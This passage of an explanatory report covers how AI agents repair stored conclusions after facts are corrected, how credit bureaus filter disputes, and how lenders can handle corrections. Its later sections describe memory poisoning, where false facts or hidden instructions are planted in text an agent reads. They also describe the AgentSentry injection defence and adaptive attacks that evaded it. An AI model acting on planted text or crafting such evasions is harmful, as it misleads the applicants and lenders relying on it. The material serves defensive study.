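In the experiments, one of the two models made no such mistakes, so the conclusions that changed were the same as the wrong ones. There were 682 of these among the 2,630 cases in which a stored conclusion had depended on a corrected fact. A method that redid every dependent conclusion would therefore have redone about three-quarters of them unnecessarily.

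### Certificates

Suppose the lender offers a lower rate to anyone who has a guarantor or a large deposit. The applicant's file shows both, so the agent stores "yes" as its conclusion. If the guarantor entry turns out to be wrong, the conclusion still stands because the deposit alone qualifies her for the lower rate. So the agent only needed to record the deposit as the basis for its conclusion.

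Let f be the rule, x the values of all the facts it uses, and S a subset of those facts. Chae and colleagues call S a certificate if the answer stays f(x) as long as the facts in S keep their values in x, whatever values the other facts take.

Listing only the facts whose individual reversal would have changed the answer can miss facts that the conclusion depends on. If the conclusion depends on "A or B" and both are true, reversing either one alone changes nothing, so the record stays empty. If both later turn out to be false, the agent has no indication that it must redo the conclusion.

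The same happens with a rule that accepts a person's identity if at least two of four documents match. Suppose the passport, bank statement and utility bill match and the tax record doesn't. The agent stores "yes", with the passport and bank statement as the certificate for that answer.

| Event | Documents that match | Is the certificate affected? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility bill proves to be someone else's | Passport, bank statement | No | Keeps "yes", which is still right |
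| The passport match proves to be a mistake | Bank statement | Yes | Checks all four documents and changes the answer to "no" |

The new answer needs a new certificate, which consists of the three documents that don't match. Two of them aren't enough, because the answer would reverse if the other two documents both matched.

Certificates save less work when a conclusion depends on exact numbers. The 45% ratio depends on the applicant's income and all her debts, but the conclusion that she is over the limit can depend on fewer facts. If her debts are $1,300, $450 and $50, the first two come to 43.75% of her $4,000 income. Since a debt can't be negative, those two alone put her over the limit. Finding that the $50 debt belonged to somebody else would change the ratio but not the refusal.

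Chae and colleagues prove that, if the conditions below hold, records containing certificates keep every stored conclusion equal to what its rule gives on the facts now in memory. This holds after corrections in any order, including several at once. The proof assumes that the rules, and the facts each rule uses, stay fixed. The agent must apply each rule correctly to what it has stored and record at least a certificate for each conclusion. After a correction, it must redo every conclusion that the records link to the corrected fact, directly or through other conclusions. It must redo each conclusion only after any others it depends on, using the current values of all the facts in its rule, including those the record left out.

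If something in a conclusion's certificate has changed, the agent redoes the conclusion from current values. Otherwise the conclusion stands, because an unchanged certificate still forces the same answer. This keeps conclusions consistent with the current values, but a wrong fact that nobody has corrected still produces wrong conclusions.

### How half the lineage can be enough

To test how much a dependency record needs to contain, Chae and colleagues built 50 histories of an assistant that monitors a supply chain. In each history, the assistant received 24 facts, such as whether a port was open, and six were wrong. The companies and ports had made-up names, so a model couldn't know about them from training. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, a check corrected it if it was wrong. As the facts arrived and were corrected, GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek Flash answered yes-or-no questions by fixed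 rules and stored the answers. Later questions depended on those answers, in up to five layers.

A language model then wrote the dependency records by listing the memories that materially supported each conclusion. At five layers, tracing these records from a corrected fact found only about half of the conclusions that had depended on it. But across all depths, tracing found 95–100% of the conclusions that were now wrong.

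The table compares five kinds of record on the same stored answers. Two models answered the questions, and where their figures differ, the table gives Luna's first.

| Record | True links included | Wrong conclusions reached | Conclusions redone per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact the rule uses | 100% | 100% / 100% | 8.2 |
| Facts chosen by a language model | 69% | 98% / 100% | 5.9 / 6.0 |
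| Facts that point towards the stored answer | 68% | 97% / 100% | 5.7 / 5.8 |
| Facts whose reversal alone would change the answer | 42% / 43% | 83% / 85% | 3.3 |
| Random links | 69% | 66% / 68% | 6.2 / 6.3 |

The random records had exactly as many true and false links for each conclusion as the language model's records, yet they reached only about two-thirds of the conclusions that were wrong. The difference therefore comes from which links a record keeps. In later runs that performed each repair live, the language model's records contained a certificate for at least 99.8% of correctly formed conclusions, compared with about 62% for random links.

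Recording the facts that support the stored answer, even when that answer is wrong, also helped the models repair some of their own mistakes. In one history, a project was ready to launch if at least two of four conditions held. Two did, but Luna stored "no", so the record listed the two conditions that seemed to fail. One of those rested on a wrong fact. When that fact was corrected, the agent rechecked its conclusion and changed it to "yes". The right answer had been "yes" throughout, so a record based on it would have listed the other two conditions, and the correction would not have led the agent to recheck its answer.

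The method in the third row of the table needs no language model, but it works only if each fact always pushes the answer in the same direction. A subsidised mortgage for people earning between $3,000 and $5,000 breaks this condition, because a higher income can help an applicant or disqualify her. On rules of this kind, the method's records identified only 41–42% of the wrong conclusions. The language model's records still identified 99–100%, because the model listed more of the facts.

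Selective repair used more tokens than it saved. Writing the records with DeepSeek took about 102,000 tokens per history, while the repairs avoided would have taken about 2,500 at most. Selective repair could still save effort overall for a loan agent that has to search files and email employers to redo a conclusion. A program with the rules built in can also write the records with almost no computation.

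The saving also depends on having spare evidence. Chae and colleagues ran a second test on chains of lookups, in which a model finds one fact in order to look up the next. In these chains, 94–100% of the dependent conclusions changed when an earlier fact did. Keeping an outdated intermediate answer cut Luna's accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553, and removing it restored the original figure. The applicant's case looks more like these chains, since her income determines her ratio and the ratio determines the refusal. If her income is wrong, the lender should expect to redo most of what followed.

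### Tether

An agent also has to notice that a dependency exists, often long before anything goes wrong. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that publish software packages. In one history, a library used a model signed with a security key, and all three passed a check. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentioned that the key had been revoked. When the user later asked the agent to publish the library, the agent's memory still had an accurate record that the library had passed, but there was no reference to the key in that record.

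The Tether system adds one field to the record of each check, listing the exact versions of the objects that the result depends on. A language model fills in this field at the end of the session, when the relevant documents are usually still in view. Before the agent reads a passing result, Tether follows the links through the whole memory. It withdraws the result if anything along the chain has failed, has no settled result, or has a newer version. The agent then sees the result as unsettled rather than failed, and can run the check again.

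The benchmark, FALLOUT, generates long histories about software, research data and manufactured parts. Its main set contains 720 requests covering 2,903 objects, of which 1,364 failed because of a fault in something they depended on. With an otherwise identical memory that lacked the links, the agent published 844 of those 1,364 objects, or 62%. With Tether, the agent published four, or 0.3%, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

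A more attentive model would not have solved the problem. In 657 cases, the agent relied on an outdated pass and could see nothing about the failure, and it published the object in 645 of them. Even when the agent and the model writing its memory could both see the whole store, the agent using memory without links published 25% of the objects that failed because of something upstream.

Those results come from histories in which the user stated each dependency in the session that checked the object. Unsafe publications rose to 9.4% when the user stated it in an earlier session and to 22.1% when the user stated it after the check. Tether had recorded only 84% and 66% of the links, respectively. The missing links explain nearly all of the failures. The agent published 40 of the 81 objects whose chain had a gap, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete.

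A loan file is likely to have the same weakness. The agent might conclude in March that the applicant can't afford a mortgage, and learn only in April that the income on her form came from the old payslip. Somebody would then have to add that link to the stored conclusion. Tether also did worse with a weaker model. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the memory and acted on it, Tether still let through 30% of these objects, because the model had failed to record either a link or the original failure.

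Tether's rule about newer versions would also need to change for facts about people. If each monthly payslip counted as a new version, every conclusion about affordability would become unsettled every month. Reconsidering conclusions this often is sensible when they depend on income, but wasteful when they depend on a past address. In the experiments, the rule withdrew 9.6% of the results that were still valid, and even after a fresh pass, Tether could withdraw the same result again at the next reading.

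### Withdrawing, rebuilding and flushing

The simplest alternative is to flush the memory, treating every earlier conclusion as unsettled after any failure. In Wang and colleagues' tests, flushing was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. It also stayed safe when the user stated dependencies in separate sessions, because it doesn't need links.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method. MemoRepair first withdraws everything that depends on the changed fact, so the agent can't use a bad conclusion during repairs. It then rebuilds what it can and restores an item only if the item passes validation and everything it relies on has also been repaired. After corrections, six existing memory systems left 76.5–90.1% of the affected items available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none.

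MemoRepair's design ensures that no affected items stay in use, provided the dependency records are complete. Deleting 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected items in use, because losing one link can hide everything further down the chain. Rebuilding items was also harder than withdrawing them. After corrections, MemoRepair restored only 45.1% of the items it could try to repair on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other. Attempting every repair would have restored 48.8% and 35.6%.

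*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team as Tether, describes a method that tries to avoid needless repairs by keeping any conclusion with at least one unaffected source. The team tested it on 150 invented cases from shopping, travel and customer support, including 34 in which a record belonged to the wrong user. It corrected the immediate answer in 85.3% of cases, but in 26.6% of those the failure returned when the agent answered the same question again from the repaired memory. Re-running most of the steps cut this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls.

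A conclusion may need to be redone even if one of its sources is correct. For example, the conclusion that an applicant is over the limit depends on both her income and her debts. If her income is wrong but her debts are right, a method that keeps any conclusion with one correct source would keep this one without rechecking it.

Chae and colleagues compared these approaches by running their supply-chain histories with live repairs. They had to adapt the rival methods to their own setting, so the figures aren't a ranking of the original systems. Errors are wrong final answers per history, and Luna's figure is listed first.

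| After a correction | Conclusions redone per history | Errors per history |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing else | 0 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Withdraw every dependent conclusion and rebuild none | 0 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Keep any conclusion that has one unaffected source | 0 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Redo every dependent conclusion | 10.8 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Redo in order, stopping where an answer stays the same | 6.8 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
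| Redo only if the certificate is affected | 4.6 / 4.7 | 0.04 / 0.00 |

In this setting, MemoRepair did the same work as the method in the fourth row. The method that keeps any conclusion with at least one unaffected source redid nothing, because every conclusion had one. Withdrawing conclusions without rebuilding them was worse than leaving them unchanged, probably because it also removed correct conclusions that later answers needed.

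The fifth method may suit a lender best. If the applicant's income changed from $4,000 to $4,100, the agent would recalculate her ratio as 43.9%, find that she was still over the limit, and stop. The method requires a full list of dependencies but no certificates. If the list might be incomplete, the lender can follow *REVISE* (2026), which redoes only the affected work when the records are good and redoes more, up to a complete restart, when they aren't.

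### From supply chains to people

None of these repair methods has a track record with real decisions about people. Chae and colleagues' main experiments use facts about invented ports and factories, and Tether's benchmark uses facts about software packages and similar objects. Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories, but those concerned software too.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, testing models on invented everyday facts about users, though not on official decisions. In one example, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, handled the change correctly 55.2% of the time. It did worst when a question assumed that the old fact still held. When the new information affected the old fact only indirectly, as the broken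 leg does, it resisted the false assumption in 14% of cases. A loan officer could easily ask such a question: "Since she can't afford a mortgage, which card should we offer her?"

The certificate result applies best to conclusions with a clear rule, such as whether a ratio exceeds a limit. A note that the applicant "seems a risky borrower" has no rule, so nobody can work out which facts would force that conclusion. Chae and colleagues point out that each claim in a summary needs its own certificate, and that a summary stored as one block must be redone if any of its claims is affected. A lender could therefore have its agent store one claim per note, along with the facts that support it.

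Flushing looks more attractive for decisions about people than for software. A software key may support hundreds of packages, but most conclusions that rest on an applicant's income are in her own file. After a correction, the lender could discard every conclusion in that file and have the agent start again from the documents. This would take little work and wouldn't depend on perfect records. The lender would still need links between files to find conclusions stored elsewhere, such as a note in her husband's file that the household can't afford a mortgage.

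Repairing the memory doesn't reopen decisions that the agent has already made. To know which ones to reopen, the lender also has to log which decisions used each conclusion. If the agent refused the applicant a credit card in June because of the note from March, the log would show that the refusal needs to be reviewed. A repair also doesn't correct information outside the lender's own systems. If the agent told a mortgage broker in March that she couldn't afford the loan, somebody has to tell the broker that this was wrong.

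## How can false corrections be kept out without turning away true ones?

Anyone who reviews corrections can accept a false one or reject a true one, and these mistakes can harm different people. If a credit bureau deletes a debt that a borrower really owes, her next lender takes on more risk than it knows, and she may get a loan she can't afford. If the bureau rejects a true correction, she may lose a loan, a job or a flat, while the bureau loses almost nothing.

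Let p be the probability that a correction is true, F the cost of accepting a false one and T the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and rejecting has an expected cost of pT, so accepting is better when:

p > F / (F + T)

If accepting a false correction would cost $20,000 and rejecting a true one would cost $5,000, a correction should be accepted only when the evidence makes it at least 80% likely to be true. But the loss from rejecting a true correction falls mostly on the person who asked for it. A company that counts only its own losses treats that loss as close to zero, which pushes the required probability towards 100%.

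### What a filter does to 1,000 disputes

A bureau with a million disputes a month can't weigh each one this way, so it may screen them first and investigate only those that pass. Suppose its filter rejects 80% of false disputes and 10% of genuine ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 disputes, depending on how many are false.

| False disputes | False ones rejected | Genuine ones rejected | Genuine share of rejections |
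|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 97 | 80% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| 700 | 560 | 30 | 5% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. It looks like a sensible precaution if 700 disputes are false, but if only 30 are, it rejects four true disputes for each false one.

A false dispute that passes the filter still faces an investigation, in which the furnisher can confirm the debt, but a genuine dispute that the filter rejects is never investigated. The filter therefore mainly saves the bureau work. It prevents false corrections only if the investigations are unreliable, which can happen when there are too many. By law, a bureau must delete what it can't verify in time, and National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes credit repair firms that use automated disputes to clog investigations and get accurate debts removed.

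### 6.6 million complaints

The best public evidence on volume comes from complaints to the CFPB. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports or other consumer reports. The number of people who complained is smaller, because one submission can name up to four companies. Someone with the same error at all three large bureaus can add three complaints to the total.

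In June 2026 the CFPB named several overlapping causes of the increase:

- credit repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool
- social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain
- AI tools that can act on a person's behalf
- new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information

It did not estimate how many complaints each had caused. Its annual report also lists more innocent causes: more people are complaining, they return more often, and they file more complaints at a time. The use of AI is weak evidence of whether a complaint is true. A person who asks a chatbot to write a letter about a real error adds to the volume just as a fraudster does.

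The closest thing to a measured share is the number of complaints that companies send back. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 for suspected fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties, together about 9% of the complaints the CFPB had forwarded. The CFPB itself judged 7% of all complaints "not actionable". If every one of these was illegitimate, they would still make up only about 15% of the total. (The total leaves out another 302,200 that companies returned as duplicates.)

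That 15% could be too low, because a false complaint that someone files in their own name looks like any other. It could also be too high, because nobody checked the companies' suspicions. One bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made over 90% of the returns for suspected fraud. The same people often complain about all three bureaus, so the imbalance probably reflects that bureau's policy more than who complained about it.

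### Are most complaints illegitimate?

Experian told the CFPB in 2025 that the vast majority of recent complaints were not genuine. Dan Smith, head of the Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade group, describes "credit washing", in which people learn to report accurate debts as identity theft so that the bureau will erase them. He says others file repeatedly about the same item. As a result, he argues, lenders see an incomplete picture of a borrower's risk, and staff have less time for genuine problems. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who works with the industry, told National Mortgage News that "the real disputes are getting lost in the shuffle".

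These are real harms, but Smith gives no figure for how common they are. According to the CFPB, the three bureaus reported relief, usually a change to the file, in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, or about 40% of those against them. Some of these changes may have removed accurate debts, and the CFPB found that companies defined relief differently. Even so, this many changes would be hard to explain if most complaints were bogus, as Experian claims.

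The bureaus have also filtered too broadly before. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) recounts that in January 2022 the CFPB criticised them for using "speculative criteria" to decide that third parties had sent complaints, and for failing to give relief as a result. A House subcommittee also found their methods too broad. The CFPB reports that in 2021 all three bureaus began giving most complaints an administrative response, which returns a complaint without resolving it. In 2022 they went back to answering most complaints. It seems unlikely that the share of legitimate complaints changed that much in a year.

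To rebut the bureaus, the National Consumer Law Center cites a CFPB figure that in 2024 companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. This figure has the same weakness as the bureaus' claims, because it depends on what companies chose to flag. In 2025 administrative responses rose to 10% of credit reporting complaints.

A bureau could settle much of this argument by fully investigating a random sample of the disputes its filter rejects. In the middle row of the table, a sample of 100 rejections would contain about 23 genuine disputes. The bureau could then estimate how many honest people it was turning away, and a regulator could check the result.

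### How the complaint portal changed in 2026

The CFPB made it harder to complain in 2026, partly at the industry's request. In a letter on 27 January, the credit bureaus' trade group asked for a notice telling people to go to the bureau first, phone-based authentication, and limits on complaints from one phone number or internet address. It also wanted people to supply sensitive details such as their date of birth, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies*.

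| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early February | Three warning pages tell people to dispute an error with the bureau and wait 45 days before complaining. They must attest that they have done so and that the complaint is true |
| 24 June | The CFPB announces that people who create an online account must verify an email address and a mobile number. Third parties must disclose their role, and companies get a new manual on how to classify responses |
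| August | The CFPB announces that it will stop publishing what consumers write in their complaints |

In its second announcement, covered in PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026), the CFPB said it was also considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who had not disputed the error first, and adding a response category for users who seem to abuse the process. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the CFPB didn't explain how it would distinguish abuse from legitimate concerns.

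The CFPB made the August change on the grounds that consumers' accounts were one-sided, according to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026). The accounts were one-sided, but they also let outsiders judge whether a company had dismissed a plausible case. ProPublica reporters had used them for several investigations, according to *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026). None of the changes had visibly solved the volume problem by 10 November, when *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (News 12, 2026) reported that complaints were up and fewer people were getting relief.

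Requiring a dispute first is reasonable in principle, because the bureau can correct its own file and the CFPB can't. But proving that the dispute took place is difficult. Equifax confirms far fewer earlier disputes than complainants report, so if only its records counted as proof, it could return more than half of all complaints from people who say they followed the rule.

The CFPB once tried a similar requirement, forwarding these complaints only if the person could give a dispute tracking number, according to the National Consumer Law Center. It dropped the requirement as too strict because some people had lost their numbers and others had struggled to file a dispute. In 2024, about 30% of credit reporting complaints were about improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without permission. The dispute process doesn't cover that, so those people may have no number to give.

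### Facts planted in an agent's memory

An AI agent that accepts corrections has the same problem, with the added risk that one false entry can affect many later decisions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or a hidden instruction into the notes an agent keeps, and the agent later relies on it as its own record. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software, because putting the text in an email, shared document or web page that the agent reads may be enough. A false entry may harm the lender, if an applicant inflates her income, or the applicant, if somebody else reports a bankruptcy she never had.

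Recording who supplied each fact is the most basic defence. If the lender discovers that one sender forged documents, it can find everything that sender supplied and use its dependency records to redo the conclusions that relied on it. The record doesn't show whether a fact is true, though, and an honest sender can pass on a forged document.

The lender can also demand evidence in proportion to the stakes. By the rule at the start of this section, it should accept a corrected street name on the applicant's word, because F is tiny. If a corrected income would turn a refused mortgage into an approved one, the lender should ask for a payslip and perhaps call the employer. The stakes depend on what the fact controls, so a new contact address needs a careful check if it would let an impostor receive the applicant's letters. The lender has to consider small changes together, or an attacker could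 remove a large debt through several small corrections.

While the agent checks a disputed fact, it can mark the fact as unsettled and run the decision with both values. In the mortgage example, an income of $4,000 leads to a refusal and $6,000 to an approval, so someone has to establish which is right. If the dispute is over whether the applicant earns $6,000 or $6,200, both values lead to approval and the agent can proceed. This would avoid much needless checking, but marking facts as unsettled gives dishonest applicants a reason to dispute true ones just to suspend them. The agent should therefore not treat a disputed debt as if it didn't exist, and the lender should set a deadline for settling the question.

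### Testing whether outside text is steering the agent

*AgentSentry* looks for hidden instructions in the material an agent receives by comparing up to four trial runs before the agent acts. Two runs use the user's actual request, and the other two replace it with a fixed question about whether the material is an attempt to control the agent. In each pair, one run uses the material as it arrived and the other uses it with the suspicious passages removed.

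AgentSentry's main alarm goes off if, under the user's own request, cutting the passages eliminates both the agent's planned action and the action the passages called for. Another alarm detects a gradual shift over three steps, and a third detects an action that an earlier passage had called for. After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the passages and lets the agent continue the task.

The researchers tested it on 949 attacks with each of three models. Newer models have since replaced all three. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Max. The last two columns come from 97 ordinary tasks with no attack, so they show how much each defence impairs normal function.

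| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks with a needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 85.6% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 0% | 6.2% | 95.9% |
| Classifier that flags suspicious text | 17.9% | 54.6% | 63.9% |
| AttriGuard, which tests each proposed action separately | 7.3% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 80.4% | 4.1% |

The list of permitted tools stopped every attack, but it also blocked nearly everything else. AgentSentry also stopped every attack, but it lowered ordinary performance by about five percentage points. The drop was two points with GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly better with the defence. No successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. With the checks, ordinary tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

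Even if a system rarely intervenes needlessly, most of its alarms can be false. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, a 4.1% rate of needless interventions means about 41 false alarms for each real one. The response to an alarm therefore matters. AgentSentry completed 92.3% of office tasks under attack, while a version that stopped work at every alarm completed 55.4%. A bureau could similarly ask for better proof when a dispute looks suspicious, instead of discarding the dispute.

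AgentSentry did worse on longer tasks, which included poisoned memories and instructions scattered across several documents. Of 96 such attacks, 11 succeeded, and the system intervened needlessly in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Protection was weaker when the planted text had to pass through more steps before taking effect.

The researchers also designed attacks to defeat AgentSentry. It stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent. The two that got through presented a false recipient for a message as ordinary information, so there was no instruction to detect. A forged payslip works the same way. Replay can show that the agent refuses at $4,000 and approves at $6,000, but it can't show which figure is true.

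It could even count against an honest applicant, because her letter is outside text meant to change what the agent does. AgentSentry isn't meant to treat a plain factual claim as an attempt at control, so it should leave "my income is $6,000" in place. But "please replace the old figure and reconsider my application" looks more like an instruction, and the researchers list the removal of useful content as a weakness. A lender would do better to take corrections through a separate form, with a field for the new value and a place for evidence, and to keep them apart from the emails and web pages that the agent treats as untrusted.

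### Who should have to prove what?

The US rule on unverified items formally puts much of the burden of proof on the credit bureau. But the bureau usually accepts the furnisher's word, and the consumer then has to prove the furnisher wrong.

Neither side should carry the whole burden of proof. A woman whose report lists a loan she never took out can't easily prove she didn't sign for it. But if the company had to produce perfect paperwork for every disputed debt, people could erase true debts whose contracts had gone missing. The CFPB notes that many consumers now ask debt collectors for the original "wet ink" contract. Some don't recognise the debt, and others may hope nobody can find the contract.

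It seems fairer to ask each side for the evidence it can most easily produce. The applicant has her payslips, so she should show what she earns. The company that claims she borrowed money should have a signed agreement, a record of where the money went, or a history of payments from her account. She would go first, but would need only enough evidence to raise a serious possibility of error, which is Huang and Grote's standard for starting a review. The company would then have to respond with evidence other than the record she is disputing.

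A company that suspects a claim is fraudulent should likewise give its reason and let the person respond. Suppose the bureau in the middle row of the table asks the 310 people it would have rejected for further proof, and 60 of the 70 honest people provide it, along with 24 of the other 240. The number of honest people turned away falls from 70 to 10. Another 24 false disputes go forward, but only to an investigation.

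### Identity checks

Identity checks are worth having because they can stop an impostor from changing someone's file, but they can't show that a claim is true. Someone who has learned to report her own debt as identity theft will still pass them. A credit repair firm can also handle the extra steps more easily than a person filing once.

Some honest people will fail extra checks or give up. Dean Kaplan runs a debt collection agency, so he might be expected to welcome fewer complaints, but he told National Mortgage News that extra authentication would do little to reduce frivolous complaints and would "absolutely deter legitimate ones". A limit per phone number would hurt families who share a phone. A limit per internet address would affect libraries, shelters and legal aid offices, where people without a connection at home go for help. Many older people also rely on shared devices or relatives.

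A filter's error rate doesn't include people who give up before filing. If 5% of the 700 people with genuine disputes in the middle row had no mobile number of their own and gave up for that reason, 35 genuine disputes would be lost before the system rejected anyone. The new requirement applies to online accounts, and the CFPB has also accepted complaints by phone and post. It says it is preparing guidance for authorised representatives, such as adults who help their ageing parents. Those routes need to stay easy to find and use, because people who can't pass an online check may have no other way to file.
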